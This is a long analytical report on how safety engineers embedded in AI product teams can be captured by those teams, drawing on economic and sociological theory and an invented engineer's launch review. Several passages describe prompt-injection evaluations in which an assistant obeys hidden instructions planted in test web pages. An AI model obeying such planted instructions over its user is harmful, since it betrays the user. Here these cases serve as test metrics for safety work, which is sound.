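# Capture of Embedded Safety Staff by the Product Teams They Sit In

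## What embedded safety staff do and what it means for them to be captured

Companies that build AI models and products employ safety staff, who work out how a model or product could cause harm and try to reduce that harm before and after release. Some belong to a central safety function, a company-wide organisation with its own managers. Others, called embedded safety staff, work day to day inside a host team, the team that builds or ships the model or product. Aircraft manufacturers, banks and space agencies have long used the same arrangement, placing people who check the work beside the people who do it.

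People have long worried that a checker who shares a team's office, deadlines and successes may come to judge as the team does. Economists call it regulatory capture when a public agency ends up serving the industry it regulates, and "capture" can likewise describe a safety engineer who ends up serving the product team.

In AI, the word "embedded" has recently also come to describe outside assessors who work inside a company. OpenAI signed agreements in late 2026 with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will examine models inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The embedded safety staff in this report are the company's own employees.

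### The working week

Job advertisements are a good source on what embedded safety staff do. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, API Safety* is a post in the company's core product and platform organisation, working on the interface through which outside developers use its models. The engineer builds safety controls and dashboards, works with researchers on safeguards against new risks, keeps those safeguards fast and available under heavy traffic, and owns projects from design through launch. The right candidate is "comfortable balancing tradeoffs across developer experience, latency, reliability, and risk", so the same person weighs risk against speed. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is a similar job in Safety Systems, the company's central safety function, where the engineer works with product teams from outside them.

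Embedded safety staff spend much of the week before a release on evaluations, which are tests of how often a model does something harmful. An engineer might plant hidden instructions in several hundred web pages, have the model read them, and count how often it obeys the page instead of its user. These tests are repeated, and Anthropic has advertised for someone to build evaluation pipelines that run during training, at launch and afterwards. If the rate is too high, the engineer turns to mitigations, which are changes that lower it, such as a filter or a limit on what the model may do without asking. Every mitigation has a drawback for the host team. A filter slows each reply a little and blocks some honest requests, so the engineer has to persuade colleagues to accept it.

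Then comes the launch review, where people from several departments go through the remaining risks. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a person who manages this process, tracking risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans and decision points from early scoping to a review after launch. A risk table usually lists the known ways the product could do harm, with a remedy and a responsible person for each. The review informs the launch decision, which is whether to release a model or feature and includes any required safety sign-off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

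A product manager usually decides what the product should do and when it should ship. The ship date determines how much time remains for testing, so an engineer who wants four more days has to ask the colleague responsible for that date.

### One engineer, two managers

Embedded staff often have two managers. One, shown by a solid line on the organisation chart, decides their pay, rating and promotion. The other, shown by a dotted line, only advises or is kept informed.

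Nadia, an invented safety engineer, sits in the team that builds a web-browsing assistant. She reports mainly to Paul, who runs that team's engineering, and secondarily to Ruth, in the central safety function. For the half-year review, Paul drafts Nadia's rating and asks Ruth for comments. Ruth writes that Nadia found the most serious flaw of the year and held up a release for nine days while the team fixed it.

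Large technology companies commonly settle ratings in a meeting, often called calibration, where managers compare their drafts so that one manager's "excellent" matches another's. Paul attends his with seven other engineering managers from the product organisation. Together they manage sixty engineers and can give about ten top ratings. Ruth does not attend. The other managers can point to features shipped and traffic served, but the only figure for Nadia's work is a nine-day delay, because harm that never happened can't be counted. Paul may argue hard for her, as a good manager would, but her rating depends on his willingness to do so and on whether seven managers with launches of their own find him convincing.

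If the reporting lines were swapped, Ruth would draft Nadia's rating and take it to a meeting of safety managers, who would see the delay as an achievement, and Paul would send the paragraph of comments. But Ruth would see less of Nadia's daily work, so a bad safety engineer who writes good memos could do well under her.

The team an employee sits in does not determine who rates her performance. In its API Safety job advertisement, OpenAI reserves the right to change pay based on individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions, but does not say who reviews the engineer. Staff who report formally to the central safety function can still have an interest in shipping products. OpenAI offers equity with both the API Safety job and the program manager job in Safety Systems, so both employees gain if the company's products do well.

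### Why companies embed safety staff

There is a good case for embedding safety staff in product teams. An embedded engineer hears of a design in the week someone proposes it, when changing it takes an afternoon, whereas a central reviewer may not see it until the launch review, when a change would delay the launch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave this reason when the company put its safety teams under a research vice-president in July 2026, saying he wanted them to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes a matching complaint about central functions, that their warnings are filed and nobody acts on them, though OpenAI disputes the article's main claim.

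Research on related kinds of work suggests the same. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) draws on interviews with 15 people at a large Norwegian financial organisation and ten days of observation of each of two teams. Data scientists there went from being internal consultants to full members of a team, which then depended less on outsiders. That team was separate from the permanent product team due to take over its work, and the handover suffered from mismatched roadmaps and the lack of a shared office. Nobody expected the data scientists to argue against a launch, however, so the study is evidence about speed and information but not about independence. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical studies, recommends building responsible AI work into the ordinary delivery pipeline and giving it explicit authority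 over decisions, which embedding alone does not provide.

### Capture and its two forms

Capture is a lasting shift in what safety staff conclude or report, driven by the host team's interests rather than the evidence. It takes two forms. In withheld judgement, a person still sees the problem but does not report or press it. In changed judgement, the person has come to see the matter as the host team does and sincerely believes there is no problem. Both can happen without threats, bribes or bad faith.

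The definition includes "lasting" because anyone can give way once. The part about evidence is a claim about whether the engineer would have reached the same conclusion from the same test results if the host team had stood to gain from a delay. Nobody can make that comparison on a single launch, so the best evidence on capture tends to come from looking at many decisions together.

An investigator can detect withheld judgement by comparing what people say in private with what they write in the review, and an anonymous survey may be enough. Changed judgement leaves no such gap, because a sincerely reassured engineer will also say in the survey that all is well. The only way to catch that error is for somebody else to look at the same results.

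Being overruled is one of three things that resemble capture but are different from it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. Leadership appoints the group's members, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026. If leaders launch against the group's advice, the safety staff have still done their job, and there should be a written recommendation against the launch. Captured staff would have recommended the launch. If a company's leaders never overrule its safety staff, the leaders may be careful, or the staff may have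 stopped recommending anything the leaders would reject.

Honest persuasion is harder to distinguish from changed judgement, since both end with the engineer agreeing with the host team. Host teams know a great deal about how people use their product, and a newcomer's first objections are sometimes wrong. But an engineer who learns from working closely with a product should sometimes find that it is worse than she thought. If two years of learning have only moved her towards launch, evidence is unlikely to be the whole cause. Even this check needs care, because a company may ask for mild advice as a matter of policy. OpenAI, for example, wants the advisory group's further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

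Safety staff with sound judgement also produce thin reports when they lack time. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), found that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities all shaped how well the testing worked. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness there, answered that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Whoever was right, a short review by itself reflects the schedule, and it becomes a question of capture when the engineer stops mentioning the tests she had no time to run.

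### An objection dropped two days before launch

Suppose Nadia's team plans to launch its browsing assistant on a Thursday. The Friday before, she files an objection. She had planted hidden instructions in 400 test pages, and the assistant obeyed them on 22 pages, or 5.5%. Paul and Ruth had agreed on a limit of 2% in the spring. On Tuesday she withdraws the objection.

In one version of the story she has a new result. A colleague spent the weekend on a filter that strips hidden text, and the assistant then obeyed hidden text on 2 of 400 fresh pages. That is 0.5%, and allowing for sampling error the true rate could be as high as about 1.8%, which is still under the limit. Someone with access to the review could see both test runs, the filter, and a limit set before either run, and could repeat the test. Small doubts remain. If she had reused the old pages, the filter might have worked only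 on those, and if she had tried five filters and reported the best score, 0.5% would make the filter look better than it is. People also tend to recheck results they dislike, so one would want to know whether the team ever reruns a test it has passed.

In the other version, nothing has changed since Friday except that Thursday is closer. Nadia writes "acceptable with monitoring" and closes the objection. An outsider would see that she closed it without a new test, which looks bad but proves little. The product manager may have told her that the launch would go to 500 invited testers and have no access to their email. That would be a decent reason to close the objection, because it limits exposure. Or Paul may have told her that the decision had been made. She may still think 5.5% is too high but be tired of being the one who says so, or 5.5% may have begun to seem normal to her.

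To tell these possibilities apart, someone could ask her in confidence how likely hidden instructions are to harm a user in the first month, and compare her answer with Friday's. Someone could also show all the facts she had to an engineer elsewhere who does not know the launch date.

| What happened | What she files | Her private estimate of the risk | The outside engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence persuaded her | A withdrawal with the evidence attached | Falls | Agrees with the withdrawal |
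| Managers overruled her | An objection that still stands | Stays the same | Agrees with the objection |
| She ran out of time | A list of tests not yet run | Stays uncertain | Asks for those tests |
| Withheld judgement | A withdrawal with little or no reason | Stays the same | Still objects |
| Changed judgement | A withdrawal, perhaps with a sincere reason | Falls | Still objects |

Even the last two rows describe one launch. They amount to capture only if the same thing keeps happening.

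### Signs to look for

Outsiders rarely see safety staff's private estimates, and companies seldom publish their review records. Outsiders therefore usually have to rely on patterns across many launches, and each pattern has an innocent explanation to rule out.

Embedded staff may report fewer findings, or rate them as less severe, than they once did or than outsiders do on the same product. For instance, a flaw rated high in March might be rated medium in September on the same evidence. But embedding should also reduce findings at the launch review, because engineers fix faults earlier, so a falling count could mean that the arrangement is working or that it has failed. Evidence from after release is a better guide. If the faults are really gone, incidents should fall and outside testers should also find less. The count should also be adjusted for testing effort, since two people testing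 for a week will find less than ten people testing for a month.

Another sign of capture is that safety work comes to be measured by the host team's metrics. OpenAI makes its API Safety engineers responsible for the availability, latency and scalability of safeguards, which is sensible because a safeguard doesn't work when it is offline. But any API team has those targets, and a filter can answer quickly 99.9% of the time while missing half the attacks. By contrast, OpenAI has advertised for an analytics engineer in the central Safety Systems organisation to define the safety metrics that other teams and leadership use. One symptom is a safety report that still includes uptime, speed and the number of reviews finished on time but no longer includes the share of attacks that got through. Sociologists call it goal displacement when the measures meant to serve a purpose replace it.

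Safety engineers may also drop objections as deadlines approach. A raw count of closed objections is misleading, because fixes tend to arrive late and engineers rightly close objections when they do. A better measure is the share of objections closed without a fix, test or new fact, compared between the last week before launch and the weeks before that. Postponed launches provide another check. If a payments bug delays a launch by three weeks, the pressure eases for a while but the safety risk stays the same. If engineers then reopen objections they had dropped, they probably never stopped believing them.

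## What economic theory predicts when a product manager decides the safety engineer's pay

Paul drafts Nadia's rating, and his own managers judge him largely on what his team ships. Economists analyse arrangements like this with principal-agent models, in which a principal relies on an agent to do work but can't directly see how hard the agent works or on what. The principal can only reward what he can measure or form an opinion about.

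### One bonus, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with schoolteachers who are paid by their students' test scores. These teachers will spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A reward for one task therefore affects every other task that competes for the same hours. How strongly an employer should reward the measurable task depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

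A small version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Nadia divides her effort between shipping work, t₁, such as fixing launch bugs, and safety work, t₂, such as looking for new ways to attack the assistant. Paul's ratings reward shipping at a rate β₁ per unit. Nobody can measure her safety work well enough to pay for it, so she does it because she cares, and b is what a unit of it is worth to her. Effort costs her

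½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of either kind of work is more tiring than the last. When γ is positive, an hour on one task also makes an hour on the other more tiring, because both use hours from the same week.

Nadia does best when one more unit of each kind of work brings her exactly what it costs:

β₁ = t₁ + γt₂

b = t₂ + γt₁

The first equation gives t₁ = β₁ − γt₂. Putting that into the second gives b = t₂ + γβ₁ − γ²t₂, and so

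t₂ = (b − γβ₁) / (1 − γ²)

By the same steps, t₁ = (β₁ − γb) / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this becomes t₁ = (β₁ − 0.3) / 0.75.

| Reward for shipping (β₁) | Shipping effort (t₁) | Safety effort (t₂) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 cuts the engineer's safety effort by about 70%, even though b, which measures how much she cares about safety, stays at 0.6. Her total effort rises, so a manager who looked only at that would see an improvement. With the reward still at 1, b would have to rise to 0.85 to bring her safety effort back to 0.47.

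The result depends on the sign of γ. Suppose that building a feature teaches Nadia where it is weak, so each kind of work makes the other easier and γ is −0.5. The same increase in β₁ then raises her safety effort from 1.13 to 1.47. This is the argument for embedding, and Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point about teachers, that if the two kinds of teaching help each other, rewarding the measurable one becomes more worthwhile. Either sign is plausible for a safety engineer at different times. While a team is designing a feature, building and checking probably help each other. In the last week before a launch, testing takes time away from launch work.

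The model also gives the reward that a company should want to offer. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the company of another unit of shipping and safety work, r the engineer's dislike of risk, and σ² the error in measuring shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with the costs above, becomes

β₁ = (B₁ − γB₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − γ²))

With γ = 0.5, the company should pay the engineer no bonus for shipping once a unit of safety work is worth at least twice a unit of shipping work, however accurately it can count what she ships. The same theory applies to a builder when the homeowner can check whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care over details. If the job is worthless without that care, and both tasks draw on the same limited attention, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for punctuality would move all of the builder's attention to punctuality.

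A flat fee works in the model because people enjoy some amount of work, and up to that limit the builder doesn't mind how he divides his time and will follow instructions. This is a problem in Nadia's case because her instructions come from Paul. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal wants both tasks done, whereas Paul is himself an agent, with ship dates in his own review. If the company gave Nadia a flat salary but left her under Paul, she would no longer have a bonus for favouring shipping, but Paul could still tell her to work on it.

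Holmstrom and Milgrom cite firms' choice of contracts as evidence. Makers of electronic components were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Both patterns fit the model, but neither study showed anyone moving attention from one task to another or involved people whose job is to object.

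If the theory is right, a company should put hard-to-measure tasks into one job with weak incentives and easily measured tasks into another with strong incentives. It should also limit the side work open to people whose main work is hard to measure. A safety engineer would then write no features and have no speed targets. OpenAI's API Safety job mixes both kinds of task, perhaps unavoidably, since Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a firm can't always separate quality from output. They also say that their model of job design "caricatures the problem".

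### Whether to report a suspicion

Safety effort determines what Nadia finds, but she still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose she suspects a fault and thinks it has probability p of being real. Catching a real fault is worth V to her. Reporting the suspicion harms her by c, whether or not she is right, because the launch slips, Paul is annoyed and her review suffers a little. She reports it when pV is greater than c, which is when p is greater than c/V. If V is 10 and c is 1, in arbitrary units, she reports anything with more than a 10% chance of being real. If c rises to 4, the threshold rises to 40%.

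A product manager can penalize a safety engineer without firing them. At Boeing, where some engineers approve designs on the regulator's behalf, the worry has been about pay and furlough rankings.

Suppose Nadia has twenty suspicions in a quarter: ten with a 20% chance of being real, five with 30% and five with 60%. On average, 6.5 of them are real. At the 10% threshold she reports all twenty, and about a third prove correct. At the 40% threshold she reports only the last five, and three prove correct. Paul sees the number of reports fall by three-quarters while the share that prove correct rises from about a third to 60%. He could reasonably conclude that the product has become safer and that Nadia has learned what is worth raising. In fact the product has as many faults as before, and Nadia now leaves an average of 3.5 of them unreported. Paul's conclusion would be sound if c had stayed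 the same, but he can't observe c, even though he does more than anyone to set it.

Nadia's dependence on Paul can also change how serious she says a fault is in a report. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on that opinion to judge them. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* gives the example of a boss who needs to know some number, has a rough estimate of it, and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, he can judge the employee only by how close her answer is to his. An employee who can guess the boss's estimate then gains by shading her answer towards it.

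Nadia's test counts leave little room for this, because anyone can repeat a test in which the assistant obeyed hidden instructions on 22 of 400 pages. But whether 5.5% is a "high" or a "medium" risk is a matter of opinion, and Paul has his own. The condition that nobody learns the truth also holds more often in safety than in most work, because a rare harm may take years to appear. Prendergast's remedy resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's, but for a different reason. He argues that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

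Some field evidence suggests that people are rewarded for agreeing with their boss. *Set up for a Fall*, a study of flattery towards corporate leaders, cites research linking ingratiation to better evaluations, higher pay and faster advancement. In one series of studies, managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a board seat elsewhere. These findings concern careers near the top of large companies. They make Prendergast's incentive credible but don't show that anyone changed a technical judgement because of it.

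Fear of retaliation can also keep people from reporting. *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2013) models a monitor who can report a misbehaving agent, and an agent who can threaten to retaliate if the principal steps in. If the principal acts on every report, the threat becomes more effective, because the agent can infer from each intervention that the monitor talked. The result may be "silent corruption", in which the agent misbehaves and no informative reports arrive. The only safety engineer in a host team is badly exposed, because if a launch stops the day after she speaks to Ruth, everybody will know she reported a problem.

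They propose blurring the connection between reports and interventions, so that the principal sometimes intervenes without a report and does not always intervene after one. In a 2014 version of the paper, they suggest getting monitors to complain first and only then stepping up enforcement. A central safety function could blur the connection by pausing some launches at random for a closer look, so that a pause wouldn't show that Nadia had raised a concern. This would also delay launches that nobody was worried about, and a product organisation would resent the delays.

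### Favours between the checker and the checked

So far Nadia has acted alone. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in a journal the following year, Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor can make a deal with the people she supervises. In his main example, a worker makes parts, and a production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty ones. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. The engineer can forge evidence to make the number look smaller.

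If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can simply pay the engineer the same amount whatever she reports. She then has no reason to lie, and he can safely cut the worker's pay when she finds faults.

Hidden favours undo this. Suppose a clean report is worth 100 to a host team, and the engineer would need at least 20 to make up for the guilt and risk of filing a false one. Any favour worth between 20 and 100 then leaves both sides better off. Tirole's own engineer cares only about income, and in the example she can always under-report, so her reports become worthless and the principal would do as well not to employ her. Tirole expects most such favours to take forms other than money. In an AI company they might be help with difficult code, a place on the next interesting project or a warm reference.

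Tirole's model gives only a limited answer on who should pay the supervisor. It compares a principal who pays both the supervisor and the worker with a principal who pays the supervisor and lets her pay the worker. The two arrangements work equally well when every payment is visible, and hidden favours harm both equally. In both, though, the supervisor's money comes from the principal. Tirole did not model a supervisor whose pay depends on the people she checks, as Nadia's depends on Paul. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were in the same position until an experiment changed it for some of them. Paul can influence Nadia without a secret favour because the company has him write her rating.

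Moving Nadia's solid reporting line from Paul to Ruth should help, because the host team could no longer offer her the largest and easiest favour. By Tirole's reasoning it won't be enough, because she would still eat lunch with the team, need its cooperation every day and perhaps want a job in it later.

Other remedies follow from the same model. The principal can tie the supervisor's pay to a later sign of quality, if one exists, such as incidents after release. Tirole also argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which he sees as a reason for using consulting firms and for moving civil servants between posts. Moving safety engineers to a new team every year or two would apply the idea, but they would lose the detailed knowledge that was the reason for embedding them. Tirole also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, because a rule leaves less for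 the supervisor to bargain over. The 2% limit that Paul and Ruth agreed in the spring is such a rule.

Some of Tirole's direct evidence comes from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied an accounting agency in Paris and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and that managers had great difficulty getting information from the foremen about their workshops. This supports the claim that supervisors form coalitions with the people below them, but it doesn't prove that exchanged favours are the cause. The foremen may simply have liked their workers or thought they were right.

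A supervisor can also accept a favour in return for not checking, which leaves no finding to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cover this bargain in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. In Nadia's team, it could be a friendly understanding that the four-day test can wait until after launch. Bac and Kucuksenel conclude that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when checking takes little effort and is likely to produce information, which suggests that automated tests give more protection than tests that need days of an expert's time.

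### Forces on the other side

These models leave out or hold fixed several things that push an engineer towards candour, such as professional standards. An engineer who thinks of other safety specialists as her real judges has a higher b and a higher V. If V rose from 10 to 40, her threshold at a career cost of 4 would fall back to 10%. A reputation for catching problems may also get her the next job, but an engineer who hopes to move into the company's product organisation has a reason to be known there as easy to work with.

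Paul and Nadia also have reason to fear a public failure. A serious incident could hurt the company far more than a delay, and Paul's managers know it. For Nadia, the threat is strongest if people could later find out that she knew about the problem, which is a good reason to have objections in writing. Her equity probably matters little compared with a promotion. If she owned one hundred-thousandth of the company, a failure that cost it $1 billion would cost her $10,000, and a delay that cost it $100 million would cost her $1,000.

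Other things being equal, the models predict the direction of the effect of a product manager's control over pay, but they don't determine its size or guarantee that it will outweigh these other forces. Outsiders don't know β₁, γ or c for any AI company. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model is best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which covers a half-yearly review but not a career.

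The models also explain withheld judgement much better than changed judgement. When Nadia keeps quiet about a 30% suspicion, she still believes the chance is 30%. Tirole's engineer knows how many parts were faulty. An engineer who has shifted her hours to shipping work has looked less for problems, and would admit it if asked. In each case her silence or neglect is a response to pay, so it should end when the pay changes. If a company moved her solid reporting line to the central safety function, she should reopen old objections, much as engineers might after a postponed launch. An engineer who sincerely thinks the product is safe would have no old objections to reopen.

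Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, comes closer to explaining changed judgement. People in his model feel better or worse now depending on what they expect to happen later, which gives them a reason to interpret public signals favourably and to remember the good ones better. On this account, an engineer with shares in a product and friends on its team could read 22 failures in 400 pages as a sign that the job is nearly finished. Bénabou still treats this as a choice that individuals make about information, given what they already want. Economists have less to offer on how an engineer comes to want the host team's success.

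## What sociology and psychology predict about goals and loyalties

Sociologists and psychologists have long studied how people's aims change at work. Some trace the change to rules and measures, others to colleagues.

### When the measure becomes the purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of goal displacement in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation adopts a rule to serve a purpose, and the rule works only if people follow it reliably. The organisation therefore rewards compliance, which in the bureaucracies Merton had in mind meant secure jobs, pensions and promotion by seniority. As a margin of safety, it also encourages staff to feel more strongly about doing things properly than the job needs. Staff gradually become attached to the rule instead of its purpose. They then apply it to cases nobody imagined when it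 was written, even where it defeats the purpose, and seldom notice the problem.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. Officials held that his time in Antarctica was time out of the country, although he had travelled with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

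A safety metric can also displace the goal it was meant to serve. Suppose a company wants its model to refuse at least 95% of a test set of 1,000 harmful requests, so that fewer people can use the model to hurt others. Forty of the requests would help someone do serious damage, and the other 960 are minor. The model refuses 930 in total, but only 10 of the serious ones. If Nadia fixes 20 of the minor failures, which are easier to fix, the model scores 95% but still answers 30 of the 40 serious requests. At first this may bother her. Goal displacement is complete when she feels that reaching 95% means the work is finished.

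The number of reviews closed by launch day is even easier to raise without reducing risk, because an engineer can close a review either by removing the risk or by relabelling it as something to monitor after release.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, an engineer who neglected the 30 serious requests for the sake of her rating would return to them if the company dropped the 95% target. Merton's official, however, would keep defending the target after everyone had stopped rewarding it.

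Goal displacement doesn't always help the host team. The officials in Balchen's case were too strict, and a safety engineer attached to her checklist might hold up a harmless release because a form is missing. Goal displacement leads to capture when the measure suits the host team, which is likely if the team helped choose it or if it is tied to the launch date, as the count of closed reviews is. Merton argued from anecdotes and other people's research, and he wrote about officials who expected to keep their jobs for life, whereas an engineer who plans to leave in three years has less time to grow attached to a rule.

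### What the Tennessee Valley Authority traded for support

An organisation's goals can also shift because it needs allies. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that the United States set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region. The TVA had powerful opponents, including private electricity companies. It handed most of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers, who worked closely with the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation takes outsiders into its policymaking to head off a threat.

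The colleges gained sympathetic officials inside the TVA and control of the farm programme. In return, the TVA gained local support, which helped to protect its electricity business. According to Selznick, the TVA then sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that worked for poorer farmers, and gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. *Missing in Action* (2015), a paper on Selznick's wider work, says he was concerned with how interest groups deflect an organisation's goals.

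A host team that invites a safety engineer to its design meetings makes a similar trade. The engineer gets early influence, and the team gets a colleague who can tell the launch review that she was involved throughout. But in Selznick's account, the organisation that took in the outsiders changed its own policy. If the host team has shared power with Nadia, the product should have changed too, perhaps because the team dropped a feature on her advice. If it hasn't changed, she attends the meetings but has no power. Selznick treated this as a separate kind of co-optation, in which outsiders share the appearance of power, or the administrative work, but not the decisions.

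The central safety function may be closer to the TVA's position, because it needs the product teams' cooperation and leaves part of its work to people who sit inside them. In that case, its own standards would be the ones to slip. For example, Ruth might agree to a 3% limit next spring because she needs Paul's help with something else, and Nadia would do nothing wrong by applying it.

Selznick studied one organisation, the TVA, and historians have argued about it. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of his book and the TVA's early years, puts more weight on conflict and on what its publisher calls "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of what looks like a trade was actually a defeat. The equivalent in a company would be managers overruling the safety staff, which is not capture.

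### Coming to say "we"

Colleagues can also change what a person wants without offering anything in exchange. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social Identity Theory and the Organization*, defined identification as a feeling of oneness with a group. Someone who identifies with a team says "we shipped it" and takes criticism of the product personally. Ashforth and Mael wrote that researchers often confused identification with commitment. Nadia could be committed to doing good work for the browsing team and still think of herself as someone from safety. She could also identify with the browsing team and still report against it, so identification is different from capture.

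They traced identification to a group's distinctiveness and prestige, to people's awareness of rival groups, and to the ordinary causes of group formation, such as contact, liking and common aims. Embedding supplies most of these. Nadia hears the host team's reasons every day and the central function's reasons perhaps once a fortnight. The evening before a launch, she and the team face the same threat. When the launch goes well, the company thanks all of them, but nobody celebrates an attack that didn't happen. The rival group can be a competing company, but it can also be the central safety function. If the team talks about "the reviewers" as people who slow it down, Nadia has to decide whether she is one of them.

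Contact with colleagues seems to contribute to identification. *Organizational identification*, which reports a survey at an academic institution, found that the size of a person's network, and the combination of strong relationships with prestige, explained identification better than belonging to a category did. A survey can't easily show which came first, since people who already identify with a workplace probably make more friends there. Sluss and Ashforth, in *Relational identity and identification*, add that research on identification had concentrated on groups and largely ignored relationships between individuals. Nadia may be loyal mainly to Paul, and if so, her loyalty might not last after he leaves, even if the rest of the team stays the same.

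### One launch at a time

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, tried to explain how loyalty and self-interest bias professional judgement. They asked why auditors, the outside accountants who certify a company's accounts, had approved misleading figures before scandals such as the collapse of Enron. The company being audited chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors often take jobs with their clients. Moore and colleagues think that most professionals don't notice the pressures that slowly slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction, and that deliberate corruption is the exception. Economists had instead treated an auditor's independence as a choice between doing an honest audit and colluding.

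In one illustration, a client captures its auditor over several years. In the first year, the auditor allows an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor allows it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation to avoid admitting the two earlier mistakes, and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, both are hiding what they did.

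Suppose Nadia's 2% limit on hidden instructions had gone the same way, with 400 test pages before each launch. The first time, the assistant obeys hidden instructions on 9 pages, and she accepts 2.25% as close enough. The next time it obeys them on 12 pages, or 3%, and she accepts that because the last launch went fine. The count then rises to 17 and to 22, which is 5.5%. The rate never rises by more than 1.25 percentage points at once, and each time an objection would imply that she should have objected before. An engineer who compared 5.5% with 2% for the first time would object at once.

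This sequence moves from one form of capture to the other. In the middle years the auditor's judgement has changed, at least in part, and by the fourth year the auditor knows the truth and conceals it. An investigator who found a cover-up could therefore be seeing the result of judgements that were sincere at first.

Moore and colleagues describe two other pressures that apply to a launch review. First, people accept a slanted proposal from somebody else more readily than they would make one themselves. If Paul drafts the risk table and rates hidden instructions as a "medium" risk, Nadia only has to let the rating stand, so she should write down her own before she sees his. Second, people who must justify themselves to someone whose opinions they know tend to drift towards those opinions, sometimes without being aware of it, and Nadia knows what Paul would like to hear. The laboratory research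 that Moore and colleagues cite supports having people answer to an expert whom they respect and whose views they can't guess. Ruth could be that person if she kept her opinion to herself until Nadia had reported.

Moore and colleagues cite several older studies in which auditors' independence and the quality of their decisions declined as the relationship with a client lengthened. They admit that research on making companies change audit firms, as a remedy, has mixed results. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* tested the theory by giving eighty experienced auditors a hypothetical case, and reports that they were unintentionally reluctant to warn investors because they feared pushing the client into bankruptcy. The result fits moral seduction, but an auditor could be aware of that fear, so it doesn't rule out a conscious decision. Another critic, Nelson, thought that people should trust the profession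 and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. That may be right as policy, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for the theory.

### Identity, status and relationships

Moral seduction still starts from a conflict of interest, usually a financial one. The law professor James Kwak looked for influences that would remain if nobody's income were at stake. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asked why American financial regulators generally adopted policies that banks favoured in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. He accepts that conventional politics and economic ideas explain much of it, but also proposes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because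 they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially.

Regulators trust people they see as members of their own group. In 2010 a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, and an executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, naming a bank regulator as their employer. Kwak notes that a large institution's main regulator typically keeps a group of its own employees on site. This is only an anecdote, but the speaker's position was much like that of an embedded safety engineer. The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* calls some cultural capture almost inevitable where central bank examiners supervise banks continuously.

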